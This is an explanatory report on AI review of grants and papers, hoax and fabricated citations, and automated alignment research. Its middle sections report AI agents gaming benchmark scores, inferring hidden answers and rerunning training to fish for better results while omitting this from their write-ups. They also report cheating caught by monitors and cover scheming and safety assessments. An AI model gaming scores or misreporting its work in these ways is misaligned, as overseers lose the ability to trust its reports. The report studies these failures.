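UKRI lets applicants use generative AI but bans reviewers from doing so, according to Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They warn that this imbalance could lead to worse reviews or longer waits. UKRI now assesses nearly twice as many applications as in 2017, and the share that succeeds has fallen from 36% to 19%.

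The same study tested whether AI reviewers notice when a proposal gets worse. Thorne and colleagues took six real proposals to one of UKRI's councils and devised 42 ways to damage them, such as inflating the budget or setting an unrealistic timetable. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that could run offline and keep the proposals confidential, in three set-ups:

- one review of the whole proposal;
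- separate reviews of groups of sections;
- a panel of five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods.

Of the three set-ups, reviewing section by section detected the most flaws and gave the most reliable scores. The panel took much more computing but did no better than a single review. All three largely missed flaws in the category the study calls clarity, which includes weak evidence and a lack of rigour as well as poor explanations. Experienced UKRI reviewers found most of the AI comments valid but too focused on compliance with the rules. A larger model might do better.

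Thorne and colleagues tested only changes that made proposals worse. There appears to be no published test of whether rewriting a real grant application more persuasively, with the same plan and budget, would raise its AI score as it can for a paper. Outsiders would have difficulty running such a test because funders and universities guard proposals closely. The six proposals Thorne and colleagues used all came from a single computer science department.

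## Hoaxes and false papers in AI literature search and summaries

A false paper can reach readers through a search tool without passing any reviewer. In the best-known case, chatbots described an invented eye condition as real, and a medical journal later published a paper that cited it. References to papers that do not exist are also a problem, and they have become much more common in biomedical journals since 2023.

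### How an AI literature tool works

Many AI literature tools answer a question in four steps:

1. In advance, the tool splits the documents in its collection into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way and ranks the passages by their similarity to it.
3. It sends the best few passages to a language model, along with the question.
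4. The model writes a summary with citations.

Chatbots that search the web often use an ordinary search engine for the first two steps.

AI search tools often rank passages by cosine similarity, q · p ÷ (|q| |p|), where q is the embedding of the question and p is the embedding of the passage. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It mostly reflects subject matter, so a false passage about a disease can rank as high as a true one.

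A false paper can reach an AI tool's answers through the collection the tool searches, especially if it includes preprints, which authors post without peer review. It can also enter through the model's training data, and the model may then repeat the claim without searching. If the paper is withdrawn, a tool that searches the live web may find the withdrawal notice, but a model that learned the claim in training keeps it until the developer trains a new model or supplies a correction.

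A summary can easily omit signs that a paper is false. The model may receive only a few passages, and the warning may be elsewhere in the paper. Even when the model has the full text, a summary of the findings would not normally mention the funding or acknowledgements. Journals also often publish a retraction as a separate notice, so a tool that uses an old copy of the paper may miss it.

### An invented eye condition

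Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where chatbots get their information. Blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids in people with the condition. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to follow a false claim from the web into language models' answers. Her team consulted doctors and patients to limit the risk of harm. The name is a clue that the condition is fake, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

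The team published two blog posts in early 2024, followed by two papers on the server Preprints.org. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April and describes software that recognises the condition in photographs. Its lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, is fictitious, and the name translates roughly as "lying loser". The paper contains several open admissions, but not at the beginning:

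| Part of the paper | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|
| Abstract | The condition affects 1 in 90,000 people and the software is 92% accurate; no admission |
| Introduction | A review of earlier research; no admission |
| Data collection | The images show "fictional individuals" |
| Results | "this entire paper is made up" |
| Discussion | The condition is very rare, "and made up" |
| Conclusions | Diagnosis is difficult because of the condition's "fictional nature" |
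| Funding and acknowledgements | Money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and help from a laboratory on the USS Enterprise |

Six of the ten main sections (abstract through conclusions) contain no admission of the hoax. A tool asked "What is bixonimania?" would probably retrieve the abstract or the introduction, since both describe the condition. An expert could still have found a mistake in the abstract, which gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red.

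The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a randomised trial in which people spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks. The methods section calls them "made-up individuals". The abstract does not, but it mentions people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", which should alert any dermatologist because the real scale has six types, numbered I to VI. The references include a paper on managing bixonimania dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease.

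Chris Stokel-Walker reported on the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the chatbot answers he described from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini gave excessive blue light as its cause, and ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched it. Some answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

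### The paper that cited it

In November 2024, *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, published a paper that described the hoax condition as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. In the discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition, linked it to blue light and said that research on the mechanism was under way.

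A condition caused by screens would help to explain their finding that patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time. But the hoax papers describe pink eyelids, and the patients' discolouration was mostly brown.

Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the hoax had not read it. That is likely, although they could have read the abstract, which contains no admission that the paper is fake. They could also have copied the reference from elsewhere or accepted it from an AI tool. Osmanovic Thunström points out that other authors may have cited the hoax in papers that reviewers rejected.

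The first preprint mentions the USS Enterprise, but the *Cureus* article contains no such clues to the hoax. Its sentence citing the preprint looks like any other in a medical paper. An AI tool that summarised the article would have found no sign of the hoax unless it also followed the reference and read past the abstract. Checking that the reference existed would not have helped, because the preprint did exist.

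*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. On 10 April, three days after the *Nature* report, Preprints.org withdrew the second hoax paper. Its notice for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), in *Bixonimania*, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been online for almost two years, although anyone who read as far as the methods section could have recognized the hoax and reported it.

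### What the chatbots had read

The dates do not quite support the common account that chatbots read two absurd papers and missed the jokes. The first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024, so a chatbot that described the disease in April had at most five days to find it, and the second preprint was not yet online. Developers take months to train and release a model, so these early answers almost certainly came from a live web search, and some may have relied on the blog posts alone.

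Osmanovic Thunström had expected the preprints to be filtered out and the blog posts to be too few to have any effect, so she was surprised when chatbots picked up both. She also believes that the *Cureus* article made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. This may be true of later answers, but the first ones came seven months before the article.

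By 2025 the hoax could also have been in models' training data. Two blog posts and two preprints are a negligible part of the text that a large model learns from, but they were nearly all the text about bixonimania. Thousands of accurate pages about asthma can outweigh a false claim about it, but no such pages exist for an invented disease, so even a model that has learned a great deal of medicine may repeat a false claim about one.

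### The missing control

Like the earlier hoaxes on journals, the bixonimania case shows that a failure can happen but not how often. The published accounts do not include how many questions the team asked or how many answers avoided the mistake.

The questions may also have made the mistake more likely. Osmanovic Thunström says a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It named bixonimania after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. A patient could have the same conversation, but most would probably stop earlier. The more realistic danger is that somebody with an eye infection delays treatment by following the hoax's advice to wear blue-light glasses for two weeks.

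The most useful control would be a real disease that is equally obscure. When doctors first describe a rare condition, the literature may consist of one case report and a few web pages, as it did for bixonimania. A chatbot that dismissed every such condition would have passed this test, but it would also dismiss real diseases that patients have. In a better experiment, researchers would invent several diseases and publish papers about them, with open clues to the hoax for only some of the diseases. They would ask a fixed set of questions about the invented diseases before and after publication, and ask the same questions about obscure real ones.

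Several chatbots began to give corrected answers about bixonimania after the *Nature* report, but by then many web articles explained that the disease was a hoax. A chatbot can now give the right answer by repeating what it finds, as it did when it gave the wrong one, so the test cannot be repeated with bixonimania. The corrected answers are therefore poor evidence that newer models are better at rejecting false claims. However, they suggest that publicly exposing a hoax quickly corrects the answers of tools that search the web.

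### Invented details in clinical language

Medical researcher Mahmud Omar has tested whether professional wording makes models easier to mislead. The Slop, a news site that describes itself as an AI newsroom, summarises two of his studies. In one, 20 language models hallucinated more when the text they received was formatted like clinical literature. In the other, Omar and colleagues found hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across six chatbots. A single invented term could be enough to produce a detailed, confident answer about something that does not exist. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes Omar as saying that these rates rise when a text looks professional and reads as though a doctor wrote it.

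The comparison between formats, which the bixonimania case lacks, suggests that a claim in a journal article or a hospital note is more likely to mislead a model than the same claim in casual language. Clinical notes are usually more reliable than casual posts, so it is reasonable for a reader who knows nothing else about a claim to trust the note more. But anyone can imitate the format, and language models make this very easy.

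The rates of 50% to 82% cover only failures on invented terms, so they do not measure how often a chatbot wrongly rejects something real, such as a rare disease. BullshitBench scores have the same limitation.

The tests also differ from literature search in that the user supplied the invented term, and models often go along with what a user assumes, as the earlier tests with nonsense questions showed. In a literature tool, the false claim comes from a retrieved document, and the user may have assumed nothing. A neutral prompt made Codex much less willing to defend pseudoscience, but rewording the question will not remove a false document from the search results.

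### References to papers that do not exist

Bixonimania came from two real preprints, but language models can also invent references outright, with plausible titles and dates and the names of real researchers. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a commentary. He checked all the references but missed an invented one that the tool had added. The journal's editor queried it, Topaz told a Chinese reporter (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*).

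Topaz and colleagues then searched for such references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited at least one nonexistent work in 2023. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

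The letter, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) quotes at length, covers 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to one particular paper.
2. Software looked up each identifier and compared the paper it belonged to with the reference as printed.
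3. If the two did not match, further software removed formatting errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that had merely garbled a real title.
4. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large databases. It classified a reference as fabricated only if none of them contained it.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The system checked so many references that wrongly flagging one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the total it reported. Three people therefore checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing how the system had classified them. The estimated precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real.

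These mistakes are unlikely to explain the increase. If they were spread evenly across the papers, they would account for more than a third of the fabricated references in 2023 but only about 3% of those in early 2026, so the true increase would be steeper than reported.

Reports of a "12-fold" increase refer to the number of fabricated references, which rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold. The two figures differ because affected papers now contain about 1.6 fabricated references each, up from 1.1 in 2023. In one surgical paper from 2025, 18 of the 30 references that the system checked were fabricated.

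The real total is probably higher. The researchers measured how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. They also excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the search could find an invented reference only if it had another paper's identifier. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) mentions a separate analysis by *Nature* suggesting that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid AI-generated references.

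### Causes and corrections

AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause, but the audit did not test who or what wrote the references. Topaz points to the timing. Language models came into wide use in late 2022 and 2023, biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to appear, and the rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024. This argument is fairly loose, since with the same delay the increase could have started anytime between spring 2023 and summer 2024. Topaz says that the study does not establish a cause, and that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in indexing and review may also have contributed.

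The rate of fabrication was about 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. The interview gives these as numbers of fabricated references, but they fit the study's totals only as numbers of affected papers. The study found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers overall, so if the figures counted references, about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews. Reviews also have longer reference lists, so each reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper. But errors in reviews probably do more damage, because doctors and people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews to summarize the evidence.

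Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained in the literature uncorrected, which leaves about 45 that a journal had corrected or retracted. A literature tool that relies on publishers' notices would have had no warning about the rest.

Later models may invent fewer references, particularly if they look up each one before citing it. In late November 2026, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The audit cannot confirm this, because it ended on 18 February 2026 and many of the papers it covered had been written months earlier. Even if nobody invented another reference, other authors could still copy the invented ones already in print.

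### How copying creates apparent support

Suppose a language model invents a trial in which a vitamin prevented migraines, and a published paper cites it. A second author wants a reference for the same claim and copies the citation without looking for the trial. A third author copies it from the second. An AI tool that searches for the vitamin now finds three papers that agree, and its summary may report that several studies support the treatment.

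If a positive result were three times as likely when the vitamin works as when it does not, three independent positive trials would multiply the odds that it works by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Three papers that cite the same real trial would multiply the odds only by 3, and if that trial never took place, the odds should not change. A tool has to trace each citation to its source to tell these cases apart, and a tool that bases its summary on short passages usually cannot do that.

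The bixonimania papers imitated this process. They cited nonexistent earlier work on the disease, which made the disease look like an established subject, and the *Cureus* article then added a citation from a real journal. Topaz says other papers are still citing some of the papers his team flagged, without any warning.

An invented reference can also become harder to detect as authors copy it. Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper that several authors have cited may get its own entry. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if no database contained it, so their audit could have missed some of the most widely copied inventions.

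## What misjudged papers would mean for automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI companies have begun to automate parts of it with AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results. People cannot carefully read everything these systems produce, so the obvious way to grade their work is with more AI. A misjudged paper could do more harm here than at a conference, because a developer might use its method to train the next model or cite it as evidence that the model is safe.

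AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI does some of the research (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives this kind of acceleration as a reason to automate alignment research too, so that safety work can keep pace.

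### How the pipeline would work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a series of models in which each one helps to align the next. One round would go roughly as follows:

1. Many copies of the current model propose ways to make the next model behave well, or to test whether it does.
2. They write the code and run the experiments.
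3. They write up the results.
4. People and AI systems grade the results and decide which ones to rely on.
5. They combine these into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).
6. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the next model, which then helps to assess its successor.

At first, people would choose the research directions and put together the safety assessment. Later, AI systems would also invent the measures of success and write more of the assessment, while people would act much like funders evaluating the results of a grant. People would then depend heavily on what the AI systems had written.

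The evidence on AI reviewers applies to steps 3 and 4. A bad idea may not look bad by the time it reaches the grader, since the agents in *PseudoBench* turned even pseudoscientific claims into polished papers. Agents4Science has already combined AI authors with AI reviewers, but nobody used its papers to decide whether a model was safe.

### Why some results are easier to grade

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research includes both:

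| Research output | How a grader can tell whether it is right |
|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Check each step; software can do this if the proof is in a formal language |
| A training method that makes a model less deceptive on a benchmark | Train a model with it and run the benchmark |
| A new test of whether a model is honest | Run the code, then judge whether the test really measures honesty |
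| An argument that a safety method will work on far more capable models | Judge the reasoning, because those models do not exist yet |
| A conclusion that the next model is safe to deploy | Judge whether all the evidence, taken together, is strong enough |

Capabilities research has more tasks with clear scores than alignment research does. Somebody who wants a model to be better at mathematics can give it mathematics problems. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the powerful model.

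Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. People find it hard to define what a bus looks like, but they can reliably tell whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

A grader that rewards confident prose could do much more damage when it judges arguments about future models than when it judges training methods. A persuasive paper can't change a training method's failing benchmark score, but for an argument about future models, the grader's opinion is the only measure available.

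The last row of the table has the further difficulty that papers can share errors. Suppose ten papers all support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If they share one doubtful assumption and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is 10%. A grader that examined each paper separately could judge every one correctly and still leave the developer far too confident that the model is safe.

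### Choosing the best of 100 papers

A pipeline that generates many papers will probably follow up only the highest-scoring ones, which makes the grader's accuracy especially important. Suppose an AI grader scores 100 papers and the pipeline keeps the top one. Let both the AI score and the score that human experts would give be measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

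expected human score = r × AI score

The highest of 100 independent scores from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning paper's expected human score is 2.51 × r. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 on conference papers. A correlation of 0.6 represents an imagined better grader:

| Correlation between AI and human scores | Expected human score of the winner | Chance that people would rate the winner below average |
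|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.38 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.51 | Practically zero |

A paper with a human score of 0.38 would rank ahead of about 65% of the others, and one with a score of 1.50 would rank ahead of about 93%. With the weaker grader, the pipeline does little better than picking a paper at random.

Writing more papers barely helps with the weaker grader. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so at a correlation of 0.15, going from 100 papers to 1,000 raises the winner's expected human score only from 0.38 to 0.49. Matching the better grader's result from 100 papers would take a paper that the weaker grader scored 10 standard deviations above average, and no realistic number of papers would produce one.

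These results extrapolate from peer review. No study appears to have measured the correlation for AI-written alignment papers. The 0.15 is also uncertain, and its plausible range of about −0.1 to 0.4 would put the winner between 0.25 standard deviations below average and 1.0 above. Mueller and colleagues also found much closer agreement between AI and human scores. AI-written papers might include some obvious failures, which would be easier to rank than conference submissions.

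The calculation also uses human scores as the standard, although they are noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS in which about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If the same were true of the scores here, and the subjective half were uncorrelated with the AI scores, the AI grader's correlation with the other half would be 0.15 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.21. The winner would then be about 0.53 standard deviations above average in the quality that reviewers agree on.

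A more worrying assumption is that the correlation stays the same among the highest scores. If the agents can revise their papers until the grader scores them highly, some may get there through cosmetic rewriting, and the top-scoring paper could be worse than the calculation suggests.

### Results on tasks with a clear score

Anthropic has published two reports in 2026 on automated alignment researchers, and both mostly avoid having an AI reviewer judge a paper. In the first, from April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers as a guide. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

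(trained model − weak model) ÷ (best possible training − weak model)

where "best possible training" is the strong model's performance after training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For example, they trained models from many random starting points and kept the luckiest, and they worked out some of the hidden answers from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but the result shows that a score of nearly 1 on one dataset may not predict good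 performance elsewhere.

The second report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Teams of five agents devised training methods for small models and tested them on several benchmarks for each problem. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

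Several features of the design make it hard to succeed through good writing or a narrow trick:

- Each agent describes its method in a short paper before it sees any results, and cannot change the paper afterwards.
- An AI monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way.
- The overall score is a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0 instead of 53%.
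- A further benchmark, which the agents never see, tests whether the improvement carries over to new material.

The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The agents' methods also scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

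They also acknowledge that their headline scores are too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The unseen benchmarks and a separate series of simulated conversations are therefore better evidence that the methods work.

This design still relies on AI judgement. Language models grade answers on some benchmarks, although they judge a model's behaviour, which is harder to embellish than a paper. The researchers, the monitor that approved their code and the model that confirmed cases of cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. That figure excludes any cheating the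 monitors missed.

The test closest to the pipeline Bowkis and colleagues describe had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus Anthropic released. The measure covered only the ten chosen problems, so the two versions could differ in untested ways.

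OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable report. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 the company advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page document accompanying Sol did not mention this.

### Write-ups that overstate the results

Even when an agent's score is clear, its account of how it achieved that score may not be honest. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and that Claude Fable 5's method did not help.

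Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a good one. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups barely credited the earlier work behind their new methods, but described the methods themselves in detail even though they had little effect.

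Owen and Bye say that these write-ups were not directly untrue. An AI reviewer with only the text would therefore have had no false statement to find, and omissions seem hard to notice, as they were in Litvak's test. The evidence against the models was in their notes and training records. Epoch AI's experiment covered a single task, which was about making models more capable, but a write-up of an alignment experiment could leave out unsuccessful runs in the same way.

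A month later, Epoch AI tested six models on work that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. If one model wrote and reviewed every paper in a pipeline, a general preference for its own work would raise all the scores without changing their order. The preference would do harm when the model had to compare its work with a person's, or decide whether a result was good enough to stop working on.

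### When the original authors did the grading

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research that has no fixed score, so they gave them the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for a major conference.

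The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had handled the engineering well and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they did not work and concluded that no such signal could. A reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

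The AI reviewers did fairly well. Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its draft, and in about fifteen rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Both agents also had access to three outside reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its assessment too much weight in their final reports. An agent that can consult several graders may therefore lose the benefit of a strict one by relying on the most lenient.

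Kirgis and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot show how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a grader that rejected everything would have done just as well. The experiment also covered only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them and had already chosen their own approach to each question. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they are probably not specific to one model.

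Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when experiments contradicted them, but their papers were still unusable. Training a model to be honest would not be enough to prevent this kind of failure.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) presents a benchmark meant to make open-ended research easier to grade. Scientists propose a follow-up to a paper and approve a list of criteria for a good answer. The AI's work is then graded against that list instead of being given a general review, which should leave less room for style to affect the grade. This approach works only if somebody can say in advance what a good answer would contain, which is hard for research that needs an entirely new idea.

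### Can alignment research be automated safely?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says "we have a real shot" but that there are many ways to fail. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he treats whether this can be done safely as the key question for solving alignment. His main concern is how people would evaluate the work, and he also worries about the risk of scheming and a possible shortage of time and resources. Experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments, so he favours automating empirical research first and using the results to make progress on the conceptual problems.

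Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about work that looks convincing but is wrong. Training on human feedback rewards research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people do not notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. An AI system might also mislead people on purpose, but Bowkis and colleagues set this aside because their argument does not depend on it.

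They accept that human research also contains errors. In most sciences later experiments expose them, as happened with the aether, the substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first clear sign could be harm caused by the approved model. A reader replying to Carlsmith on the forum LessWrong, under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, similarly argues that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on "potentially faulty human judgement".

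Anthropic's researchers expect much more from measurable tasks. Wen and colleagues think automated research is already practical on problems with a clear score. They argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that lack one, because a weaker grader could reliably train a stronger researcher. They see designing good evaluations as people's main job now. Chen and colleagues respond directly to Bowkis that an objective benchmark decided whether a method worked in their study, so a persuasive mistake could not get past a human judge. They add that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

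The two groups therefore disagree less about present results than about how much benchmarks can advance the field. Designing an evaluation is itself a fuzzy task. If a benchmark for honesty measures something else, every method an agent optimises against it will inherit the mistake, even though the scores will look excellent. Chen and colleagues also note that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

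Better graders could help with the rest. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate a claim, so that a person has to judge only the point that decides the debate. Bowkis and colleagues consider such methods promising but incomplete, because some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge and nobody has a good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

Researchers could already test whether AI graders would miss serious errors in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. The results would show which errors go undetected and how serious they are. Experiments on conference papers can give only indirect evidence of this.

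## Checks that do not depend on how a paper reads

Good writing cannot make a missing reference exist or change the number a program prints. Some checks rely on facts like these instead of a reader's judgement of the text. Each catches only some kinds of bad paper:

| Check | Nonsense text | Pseudoscientific text | Fabricated paper | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up references | If a program invented the references | Rarely | If the references are invented too | Errors in references only |
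| Rerunning code on the original data | Yes, as there is usually nothing to run | Only if the numbers are wrong | Yes, unless the data are invented too | Wrong results, but not bad reasoning |
| Statistical consistency tests | Rarely | Sometimes | If the invented numbers are impossible | Some changed numbers |
| Records of where data came from | Yes, as there are usually no records | Only if the evidence is invented | Yes, unless somebody forged the records | Changed numbers |
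| Machine-checked proof | Yes, in mathematics | Yes, in mathematics | Does not apply to experiments | Any faulty step in a proof |

The table omits cosmetic rewriting because it adds no scientific fault to catch, and it cannot improve the result of any of these checks.

### Looking up every reference

Software can extract each entry from a bibliography and compare its title and authors with the records in scholarly databases. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from four conferences and report a cost of about $0.04 per paper for one scan. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, who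 do not systematically audit reference lists.

The main weakness is false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand:

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
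| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart on this test. The test was small, with references from only three documents, and it counted references as bad if they had errors such as a wrong journal name, not only if the works were invented. Many of the tools' mistakes came from misreading PDFs or from gaps in the databases.

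A person can usually settle a flag of this kind in about a minute by searching for the title. But if a tool wrongly flagged half of the references in 10,000 papers with 40 references each, the conference would need about 3,300 hours to clear those flags.

A clean result is only weak evidence that the research is sound. The *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania would have passed, and so would a paper that reported an invented experiment but cited real sources.

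### Rerunning the code

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 144 AI-written papers against their code. The agent listed every number in the results, read the code for contradictions and ran it when reading was not enough. Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, could not settle 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated.

"Fabricated" here means any mismatch between a paper and its code, including an honest bug. The most common cause was a program that used simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment. Of the 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with code, 16 contained at least one mismatch. Agents4Science's AI reviewers had missed more than 85% of the fabrications that the agent found in the conference's papers.

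Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 accusations the agent made about a sample of 30 papers. When the system ran on Codex instead of Claude Code, it made 337 accusations about the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude Code version missed at least 128 fabrications.

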